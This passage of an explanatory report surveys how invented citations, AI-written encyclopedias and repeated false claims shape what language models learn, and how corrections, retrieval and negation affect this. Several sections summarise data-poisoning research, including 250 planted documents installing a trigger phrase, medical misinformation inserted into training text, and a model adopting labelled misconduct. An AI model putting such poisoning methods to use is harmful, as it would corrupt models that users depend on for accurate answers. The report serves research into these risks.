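Smaller studies confirm that some papers cite invented references, though these are still a small share of all references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and, after manual checks, confirmed that 30 were invented. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In a sample of 50 surveys of AI research, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13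 invented references, all in four papers. The worst of the four had seven among its 336 references, so a reader could check dozens without finding one.

An invented reference becomes more convincing when other papers cite it. In 2026 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, came across a manuscript, submitted to a journal he edits, that cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how he searched for the title and found it elsewhere with a co-author and a different journal, a version that didn't exist either. He then searched Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and found papers that cited the article.

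Google Scholar can list a work because other papers cite it, even if nobody can find the work. A researcher who looks up a fake title may therefore find apparent confirmation that it exists, according to Information Matters. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Tay adds that such references existed before language models.

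The study by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness. Its final check counted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed papers consistently citing a work with that title. The most widely cited fakes could therefore have passed, which is one reason the true total may be higher than the estimate.

Papers can share a fake reference without having copied it from each other. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a follow-up study of the reference that Williamson found. The study concluded that models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways rather than inventing such references at random. Two researchers who ask a model about the same topic could therefore get the same nonexistent paper without reading each other's work. Their errors would have a common cause, like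 those of the two journalists at the press conference. The mismatched details that Williamson found fit repeated invention at least as well as copying, but a careless copyist could also have changed them.

### AI-written encyclopedias as sources

Chatbots that search the web can use AI-written text as soon as a search engine has indexed it. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that its content soon appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. According to Tech Digest, the Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, mainly on relatively obscure topics.

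Storyboard18 reports that Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, though The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* says it was still a minor source overall. An analyst quoted by beSpacific observed that ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among its first sources, whereas Google's AI Overviews usually cited it alongside several others.

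Several citations don't necessarily make a claim better supported. Early reviewers found that many Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's, so an answer that cites both encyclopedias may rely on only one source. A Grokipedia citation doesn't make an answer false, and these counts don't measure how many answers were wrong. They do show that one company's chatbot can use another company's AI-written text as a source.

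It is harder to show that models pass their inventions on to later models through training. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that future models may reproduce fake references if they train on papers that contain them. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) raises a similar concern about encyclopedia articles, citing a 2024 estimate that over 5% of new Wikipedia articles contain passages probably written by AI. Neither paper reports an observed case. To document one, researchers would need to identify a falsehood that one model invented, find it in a later model's training text, and show that the later model repeats it because of that text. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" comes close, but it originated in a scanning error rather than a model.

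### How the origin disappears

In all these cases, the amount of text grew much faster than the evidence. Dozens of publications repeated a student's joke about Alan MacMasters without adding evidence, and hundreds of citations of the 1980 letter added no patient data.

The claims lost the link to their origin in different ways. Newspapers didn't name Wikipedia as their source, while researchers cited reviews instead of experiments or left out the limits of the original finding. An invented reference had no real publication behind it. Comparing the wording of documents can't show that a cited paper has no relevant data.

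Reading more copies wouldn't have exposed these errors. Adam looked closely at a photograph, Greenberg compared claims with the experiments behind them, and Williamson knew what he had written. A language model that has only the copies, whether in its training text or its search results, lacks the information these three used.

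## Do models learn whatever their training text says most often?

Models learn from web text that contains copies like those in the cases above. A copy counts as much as the original in training, so repetition should affect what a model learns, and experiments confirm that it does. But the amount of text that contradicts a claim also matters, and so does the kind of text in which the claim appears.

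### Why training favors frequent claims

The formula for the training penalty showed that the best forecast matches the frequencies in the text. If 100 passages begin the same way, and 90 of them end in A and 10 in B, training pushes the probability of A towards 0.9.

The model's answers can exaggerate this majority. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token will answer A every time, even if A's probability is only 0.6. One that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes answer B.

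If 80 of the 90 passages that end in A are copies of one of the other ten, each copy counts as much as an original unless developers remove duplicates before training. Removing the copies leaves ten passages that end in A and ten that end in B, so the best forecast is 50% for each.

Other cues can separate the two answers. Suppose all ten passages ending in B come from encyclopedias, and so do two of the passages ending in A. When the preceding text reads like an encyclopedia, the best forecast gives B a probability of 10/12, or 83%, although B is rare overall. So a model can learn both answers, and its reply may depend on which kind of text the conversation most resembles.

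None of this gives true statements an advantage. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favor true statements when false ones appear equally often. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and divide the rest among the possible wrong ones.

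When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it did so 48.8% of the time, just under half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. The model favored the more frequent solutions even when they were false. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the rule.

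The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The models were also trained only on these problems, whereas a commercial model can learn from much other text that bears on a claim.

Errors also do less harm when they are scattered across many wrong answers. Suppose half the passages give the right answer and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so its most likely answer is correct even if it has no preference for truth. AskMSR benefited from the same pattern when it counted answers on the web. Copying removes this protection by concentrating the errors on a single wrong answer.

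### Facts that appear often

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied how frequency affects whether a model learns real facts. They tested OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, at many points during its training. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris".

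The more documents mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, the more likely the model was to recall the fact. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of the document count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. The pattern was weak after 10,000 steps but strong after 30,000. In Russian, the model recalled almost every fact whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 documents.

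Frequency is less useful for predicting individual facts. The best simple rule for English predicted that the model would recall a fact if at least 108 documents mentioned both terms. This rule was right for 82% of facts, but the model recalled about 80% of English facts, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in Catalan text, for example, because it had learned them from English text.

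How well a model learns a fact may depend on both how often the fact appears and how much of the subject's coverage it makes up. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared models' answers with how often the subject and the correct answer appeared together. This count was the best predictor of accuracy for films and songs, with partial correlations of up to 0.39, but not for basketball players' birthplaces. Among facts with similar counts, models did better on those that made up a larger share of the subject's mentions.

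These studies mostly show that models remember well-covered facts. They don't show that a model will repeat a well-covered falsehood. They also leave open whether frequency itself causes the better recall, because facts that appear often may also appear in clearer sentences or more varied contexts.

### Wrong answers that often appear with the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked at mistakes instead. They tested GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, and counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same training documents. When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, the model answered London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents. The correct answer, Detroit, appeared with it in 19. The model also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia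 in 1,744.

In 38% of the model's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. The share rose to 95% for facts whose correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. Such a high share is to be expected, because almost any other plausible answer would have appeared with the subject more often. In the other 62% of all mistakes, the wrong answer did not appear more often than the right one, so something else must explain them.

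Kang and Choi illustrated their idea with a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words often appear together. A year later, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, gave the same mistake as an example of what earlier studies had shown. This is a small case of the distortion Greenberg found in medicine, where researchers cited suggestions as findings.

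More recent models also make similar-looking mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 to choose between the two names without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini, which had helped to write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek without its reasoning mode.

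Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. When Claude had little time to reason, 61% of its errors were on questions where it got both underlying facts right when asked about them separately. When Hu and colleagues put profiles of both scientists in the context, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent associations from training override the decisive fact, but they could not measure how often those associations appeared because the models' training text isn't public. Their one indirect test went against the simplest version of the idea. If models favored whoever appeared most often, they should have erred more when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but they erred less in every model setting. A narrower association, such as one between a scientist and a particular award, could still explain the errors, but nobody has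 shown this.

### Repeating a sentence and learning a fact

A model can learn that two words go together without learning how they are related. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts about countries, cities and animals. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. The other set expressed each fact through a small puzzle, which might give each of three cities a color and then say that Andoria's capital has the color green. Since all three cities appeared in the passage, the model couldn't find the capital just by noting which city appeared with Andoria.

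Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered direct questions perfectly, but they differed on questions that required them to use the facts.

| Task | Trained on direct statements | Trained on puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58% | 99% |
| Question that combines two facts | 39% | 93% |

After training on direct statements, the models also gave Copperton about the same probability whether the sentence began "The capital city of Andoria is" or "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned to associate Copperton with Andoria, but mostly without learning what the sentence meant.

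Zhang and colleagues then examined where a model stores each kind of learning. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they reset the newly trained weights a few layers at a time to see which abilities disappeared. After training on direct statements, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of layers after either kind of training. The researchers concluded that models store co-occurrence and factual association in largely separate places.

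The experiment used only 20 pairs of invented facts, and the models may also have learned from the puzzles how to handle questions with several options. Real coverage of a subject is more varied than ten versions of one sentence. Still, the results suggest that training on many near-identical copies of a claim could lead a model to repeat it without using it consistently elsewhere.

### Experiments that change the training text

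The studies of recall and mistakes compare facts that differ in many ways besides frequency. To test cause and effect, researchers have to change the training text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on passages about 52 subjects. Some passages stated a fact correctly, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, while others made a plausible false claim, such as that the tiger is. The passages imitated news reports, encyclopedias, forum posts, social media and academic papers.

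| False share of the added passages | Share of answers that were false |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither the true nor the false version stayed fairly stable, typically between 25% and 35%, so the false passages mostly led models to give false answers in place of correct ones. This change often came suddenly, after long stretches of training with little effect.

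When half the added passages were true and half were false, the models still gave false answers less than half the time, probably because they had learned the true answers in their earlier training. The percentages in the left-hand column cover only the added text, which contained nothing but these facts, so they don't show what share of everything written about a subject has to be false before a model repeats the false claim.

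For a stricter comparison, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one copy of each model on statements giving countries false capitals and another on matching statements giving the true ones. With 1,000 statements for each country, eight models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

The false capitals had much less effect when the models had to use them in a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training, partly because it could correct one wrong answer. But even on single questions where the true and false capitals required different answers, the smallest model favored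 the answer that fit the false capital only 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

False training also caused other errors. Gemma-2-9B led the program to the right capital in 88% of games after truthful training and 62% after false training. More than half of the drop came from choosing cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. Asking the models only for the capital would therefore overstate how far they used the false fact and miss some of the damage.

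Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that had spread in real life. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales said that 183 people faced legal action and that 24 had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook users turned this into a claim that 183 arsonists had been arrested. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

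Fifteen of the model's 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in 3 answers from a model trained on corrected versions of the posts and in 1 from a model trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the first model's 15 claims came in reply to questions that didn't mention arson. Its results varied between repeated runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12, but neither comparison model made the claim more than once in any run. In a further test, passages that used the misleading wording about arrests led to the same claim even when they gave the correct figure of 24.

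These experiments show that repeated false text can cause false answers. They don't separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of the number of sources, because the models had no information about where each passage came from.

### How few documents can be enough?

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that a small number of planted documents can change a model's behavior regardless of its size. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on far more ordinary text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

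The documents in this study taught the models to produce meaningless text after a particular phrase, so the study didn't measure beliefs. The models otherwise behaved normally. The researchers said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behavior.

The result is consistent with the idea that models learn frequencies, because the relevant frequency is how often words follow a given piece of text. The chosen phrase hardly appeared outside the planted documents, so nearly all the training text that followed it was meaningless. "Vegetative electron microscopy" may have spread for the same reason. A false claim about an obscure person may have no accurate text to compete with, whereas one about the capital of France competes with a huge amount. That would make it easier to corrupt what models learn about obscure subjects, though this experiment didn't test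 it.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published by Alber and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2025, came closer to measuring false claims because it examined what the models wrote. The researchers replaced a tiny share of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models wrote more harmful medical errors but did as well as before on standard medical tests. However, the paper describes the misinformation as a share of the text, not as a fixed number of documents.

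### Learning which kinds of text to follow

Models learn more readily from some kinds of text than from others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles, with five versions in each style. After training on both a newspaper and a novel version, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of tests. The figure was 60.7% for newspapers over social media and 59.5% for correct spelling over poor spelling. The conflicting versions appeared equally often, so frequency couldn't explain the difference. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

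Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned which styles usually agree with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, most of the other biographies supported the first group. When the two groups disagreed about different people, and no other text supported either side, the model favored the first group. This preference grew with the size of the majority that had supported the first group, and it was close to 50% when both groups had equal support.

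The same method could undo the original preference for newspapers. That preference disappeared when other text supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels.

A model can learn to favor some kinds of text over others, so a minority claim can have more influence if it comes from a reliable kind of source. But the model learns which kinds to favor from their agreement with the majority of the text, and it has no independent way to learn which sources are accurate. If false claims dominate the text, the model may learn to favor the style they are written in. Favoring formal text would also have done little to protect a model from the Alan MacMasters hoax, which spread through newspapers and books.

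The preferences in this experiment were modest, and Li and colleagues studied additional training on invented biographies, not a model's main training. Nobody has yet measured how much such cues reduce the effect of copied claims in a large commercial model.

### Changing what a model has learned

Training a model further to turn it into an assistant can change which of several learned answers it gives, but doesn't necessarily remove the effects of frequency. Kang and Choi found that training models on factual questions greatly improved their answers, but rare facts remained harder than common ones. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had both received extensive further training, although they had to estimate frequencies from another model's training text.

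Corrections can also be incomplete. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals and then on the true ones, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but the decisions that depended on those answers did not recover.

Another way to correct a model is to put different information in its context. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave older models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave the capital it had learned instead of the one in the statement. *LMEnt* (2025) similarly found that a model was less likely to switch to a new answer in its context if the original answer had often appeared with the subject in training. Both studies replaced true answers with false ones,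 so keeping the learned answer was useful. If a model has learned a false claim from many copies, the same tendency could make the claim harder to correct with an accurate document.

### Popular myths

If frequency alone decided what models say, they would repeat popular myths, and early models often did. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2021 to test models on questions that people commonly get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they had learned common misconceptions more thoroughly. Krestnikov notes that such mistakes fit a training objective with no built-in preference for truth.

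Later models can answer many of these questions correctly, but they may still be following frequency. People have written a lot of accurate text about well-known myths, so the myth may not be the most common answer in the training text. The benchmark's questions and answers have also been online for years and may have been in the training text themselves. Better training could also explain the good scores.

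TruthfulQA can also miss newly learned falsehoods. Churina and colleagues' false passages changed many of their models' answers about the 52 subjects, but scores on TruthfulQA and a second benchmark remained largely stable. For example, a model can say correctly that watermelon seeds are harmless and still say that the tiger is the fastest animal.

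## What happens to claims that are repeated in order to be denied?

A page that debunks a claim usually has to repeat it. An article explaining that watermelon seeds are harmless mentions the seeds and the supposed danger, just as a page spreading the myth does. Such articles therefore add to the volume of text about a false claim, and they help a model only if it takes in the denial along with the claim. The denial can get lost in training, during search, or when the model reads the results.

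### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on invented documents that presented a false claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then repeated the training with a notice at the top of every invented document. A short version said that someone had planted the document to make language models believe something false, and a longer one also identified the false parts.

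The notices made the model less likely to accept the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the notice and correctly labeled the contents as false.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found much the same in Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and strongly worded notices before and after each document said the contents were untrue. Penman counted how often the trained model identified the claims as fictional.

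| Subject of the documents | Trained without notices | Trained with notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| A dentist | 30% | 0% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% |
| Mixed subjects | 7% | 12% |

The 30% for the dentist is very imprecise (plus or minus 20 points), so the table doesn't show that notices do harm. But it gives little evidence that they help either, since the only improvement was small, from 7% to 12% on the mixed subjects. Mayne and colleagues had earlier named this effect Negation Neglect. According to Penman, they also found it in behavior, where a model trained on examples of misconduct labeled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

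One possible reason is that the training penalty applies to every token. If a document has 540 tokens of false story and 60 tokens of notices, 90% of what the model learns to predict is the story. The model could in principle learn that the story only appears next to a notice, and leave it out of its ordinary answers. Mayne and colleagues found that this solution exists, but that further training tends to move the model away from it. Penman mentions the relative length of the notice only as a possible explanation, and nobody has confirmed it.

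### Corrections that training does pick up

Some kinds of marking work better. Slocum and colleagues also trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They think this is because the model could already play a role, so the training changed the role without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents than at the start of conversations.

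A mark can also work if earlier training has given it a meaning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models first saw statements carrying one of two tags, one for reliable sources and one for unreliable ones. In later training, they absorbed more from new statements with the reliable tag. An informal experiment by gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, suggests the same. Stating that the document was false had little effect, but naming a known fiction author as its source, or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim, significantly reduced how far the model accepted the claim. A forum post is weak evidence, though the result would make sense if models have seen many novels and expert rebuttals in training and few documents that begin with a statement that they are false.

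Penman's own remedy changes the training process instead of the text. A small additional program adjusts the updates to the model's weights so that the model learns the documents' contents as fiction. Models trained this way identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents carried no notices. But the method only works if someone knows which documents are false before training starts.

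Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, report a more encouraging result with text alone. They took 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers, paired each with a correction, and mixed these pairs into a larger set of truthful questions and answers. Training on this mixture raised the average share of new false claims that four small models rejected from 45.8% to 76.0%. Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones.

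The results probably differ because Raza and colleagues trained models to respond to a false claim with its correction, whereas the marked documents trained models to continue the false story. However, the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The models' general knowledge scores barely changed, which suggests that they weren't refusing everything. Raza and colleagues left the risk of excessive refusal to future work.

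It is hard to say how much of this applies to debunks on the web. A typical fact-check argues against the claim from beginning to end, which gives a model far more denial to learn from than a notice around a false story. The experiments with notices are closer to what happens with satire, archived hoaxes and retracted papers. They also packed thousands of documents about one claim into a short round of additional training, unlike the way a large model first learns from the web.

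### Finding the denial in a search

Many search systems compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a program trained to give related texts similar lists. The system converts the question into an embedding too, then looks for the documents whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. It usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

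Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for the topic and one for the stance. "X causes Y" is (1, 0.2) and "X does not cause Y" is (1, −0.2). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04), or 0.92, so the system treats these opposite statements as nearly the same. The neutral question "Does X cause Y?" is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with each statement is 0.98, so the question matches both equally well. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers and don't separate topic and stance so neatly. But training a system to find relevant documents does little to make it give stance much weight, because a claim and its denial are both relevant to the question.

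The NevIR benchmark tests whether search systems can handle negation. It uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two questions, one matching each document. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original study found that most systems did no better than guessing. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems. The best were language models that read a whole list of search results and reordered it, but even these did worse than people. Training a system on NevIR also didn't reliably improve its results on another negation benchmark.

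A larger benchmark shows that current embeddings still have the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims. For instance, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. This produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. They recorded how often three search methods scored the original higher, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

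| Search method | Pairs with under 2% of the text changed | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina embeddings | 56.3% | 52.2% |

BM25, a pre-neural search method, distinguished the versions much better than the embeddings did, but that probably doesn't mean it handles denial well. It scores a document mainly by the words it shares with the query, so an edit that replaces one of those words lowers the score whatever the new sentence means. The original also isn't necessarily the version a user needs, since on the web the page with the negation may be correct.

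Ranking pages without regard to stance helps debunks, because someone who searches for a myth in its believers' words will also find pages that reject it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, noticed this when they searched for statements such as "aspartame is safe" and got pages arguing that the sweetener is unsafe. But if the ranking doesn't favor either side, the balance of the results depends largely on how many pages each side has published.

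The denial can also disappear when the system cuts pages into passages. A fact-check may quote the claim in one paragraph and refute it three paragraphs later. If the system keeps only the passage most similar to the question, it may keep the quotation and drop the refutation. The benchmarks above don't measure how often this happens.

### Reading a correction in the context

Once a denial is in the context, the model still has to interpret it correctly. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), language models have long had trouble with negated sentences. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces some of this trouble to how a model uses information it has already computed. In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, before assistant training, a simple classifier could perfectly separate true negated statements about geography from false ones using the model's internal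 activity, but the model's own answers tended to reverse the two. Assistant training fixed this, so a current chatbot is unlikely to misread a plain "not".

Weighing a denial against a claim is harder. Wan and colleagues gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and two web passages, one arguing yes and one arguing no. They told the models to use only those passages, and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage when it was paired with opposing ones. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, all now several generations old.

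They then edited the passages to see what would make them win more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more neutral tone either had no effect or made it win less often. Adding a single line that repeated the question and said the passage was about it made the passage win substantially more often. The models thus gave more weight to a passage's relevance to the question than to the marks of credibility that matter to people. A careful debunk could therefore lose to a bare assertion, though a debunk that used the exact question as its heading might do well. How far this holds for today's models is uncertain.

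Later tests suggest that models handle false claims better when they are given a correction than when they have to supply it. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers added misinformation to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly, and told the models to correct it. The models corrected it 48% of the time and followed it 31% of the time. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. The models judged the claims unreliably on their own but did better when given selected evidence.

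In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, a model trained on Facebook posts learned to say that police had arrested people for arson. When the question included an explanation of the different kinds of legal action, the claim disappeared from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of people charged. These were only a few answers from one small model, but they show that a correction in the context can override a false claim from training. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the claim may return without it.

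### How corrections work on people

People also keep using false information after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* is that the claim and the correction both remain in memory. Someone who remembers the details of the correction will reject the claim, but someone who has forgotten them may only feel that the claim is familiar. Repeating the claim strengthens that feeling.

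The evidence for the familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction increases belief in a claim by repeating it, was always thin. Some researchers argued that this can happen, and many guides therefore told journalists and teachers to repeat myths as little as possible. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished study by Skurnik and colleagues, in which people read a leaflet of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and, half an hour later, misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. Pluviano and colleagues also reported a backfire in 2017, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, could not reproduce it.

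For people, a correction usually leaves some of the false belief in place but seldom strengthens it. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues fits this, since people rated repeated statements as less true when the statements had first appeared with a cue that they were false. The models that Slocum and Penman trained did worse, because the notice had little effect for many claims. The comparison is loose, however, because people in these experiments saw a claim a few times, while the models trained on thousands of documents that asserted it.

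Tian and Rizoiu found a closer parallel as training continued. When asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, the model trained on the Facebook posts at first gave the false figure of 183 in 22 of 48 answers. Later it did so in only 3. Yet errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 on decisions that depended on whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, because the model now gave other figures that were also too high. The researchers compare this to people who forget an exact number but remember the gist. A model trained on neutral text also made more errors over the same period, so part of the rise had another cause.

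Their experiment with false capitals shows that a late correction can be very incomplete. Models retrained on the true capitals again answered direct questions correctly, but in the guessing game they found the right capital in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from a random choice among eight cities. Models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals succeeded in 88.4%. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true capitals alongside the false ones, with models finding the right capital in 82.7% of games after correction. Accurate text may therefore do more good when it appears in training together with a false claim than when it is added later, although the result comes from a single small model.

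### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings, but copies of the text still circulate. The journal's own copy may say "RETRACTED" before the title, while copies made earlier have no notice. A model can therefore learn the findings from many documents and the retraction from only a few.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this with 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. All the retractions happened before October 2023, early enough to appear in the training text of the study's three open models. The models received each paper's title and abstract and had to state, without web access, whether the journal had retracted it.

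| Model | Retracted papers it identified |
| --- | --- |
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

The models often justified a wrong answer by noting that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the text instead of recalling information about the paper. Even when they were right, they usually gave partly or completely wrong reasons. Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity, for example, but attributed the retraction to fabricated data, which the journal's notice did not mention.

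In a comparison set of 34,070 other papers, the models made 55 false claims of retraction with the full text and 28 with only the title and abstract. This low rate means the models weren't guessing when they identified real retractions.

These models were asked directly about retraction, which people asking about a treatment or a theory would seldom mention. An earlier study, led by Thelwall in 2025, used a list of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and suggested that models may never consider a paper's retraction when someone asks about its subject. A chatbot with web access could find the paper's status, but only if it searches for it.

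### Are famous myths safer?

A famous myth attracts debunkings, which add accurate text that can compete with it. Some evidence suggests that this protects models. Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge of the world were the hardest to make a model accept, and were also the only claims for which notices helped. For example, a model that has read a lot of accurate text about gravity has learned information that contradicts a false law of gravity.

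How a debunk is worded probably matters too. Saying that Sydney is not the capital of Australia puts the two names together again, while saying that Canberra is the capital gives the model a correct answer to learn. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the corrected Facebook posts replaced the false account instead of repeating it with a warning, and they led to far fewer claims of arson arrests than the originals.

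Thelwall's results show that wide discussion of a retraction isn't enough for models to recognize it. The test used some of the most discussed retractions of their time, and each model still missed more than 80% of them. However, the models tended to recognize the same papers. All three identified 14, while chance would produce about one such paper in every two tests, and all three missed 125. The models had presumably learned about those 14 from similar training text, perhaps because those retractions received wider coverage. Thelwall didn't measure that coverage or test lesser-known retractions, so we still lack a comparison between famous and obscure papers.

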